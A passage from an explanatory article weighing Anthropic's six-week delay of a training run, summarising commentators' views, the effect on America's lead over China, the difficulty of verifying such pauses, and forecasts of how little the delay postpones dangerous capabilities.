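| Arbel and Tokson | A normal precaution that should not depend on one company's goodwill |
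| Rendall and colleagues | A good decision, especially if Anthropic shares what it learns about safety |
| Dodge and Hochberg | A free gift of time to China |
| Kreps | Unhelpful if it prolongs the uncertainty, though announcing it publicly was right |
| Vaynman and Volpe | Very hard for a rival government to check |

Dodge and Hochberg might be less hostile than they appear in the table. They want to keep China from getting American AI, and better security at Anthropic would make its models harder to steal. A six-week delay that prevented one theft could preserve more of the lead than it gave up.

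Even in this small case, the delay is hard to verify. China's government can read Amodei's essay, but it cannot easily see whether Anthropic's chips are idle, serving customers or doing the research that the company says will continue. If Beijing had promised to match the delay, Washington would have had the same difficulty checking.

The comparison with a 93-day lead assumes that the whole American frontier stopped, which it did not. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible when one company delays one training run while its competitors and its own researchers keep working. However, the estimate comes from a model, and nobody can check it against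 a world in which Anthropic did not wait.

If the estimate is roughly right, the delay shortens America's three-month lead by only two or three days, or about 3%, so the complaint that Anthropic has helped China is weak. But the delay also gives the world almost no extra time, and it barely counts as pacing by the AI Futures Project's definition.

Any benefit from the delay will therefore depend mostly on how Anthropic uses the six weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies still didn't seem to be using the time to put serious preventive controls in place. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions.

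If every leading American company stopped for the same six weeks, dangerous capabilities might arrive several weeks later instead of two or three days. The American lead would also shrink more, perhaps by close to the full 42 days, unless Chinese companies also stopped and could prove it.
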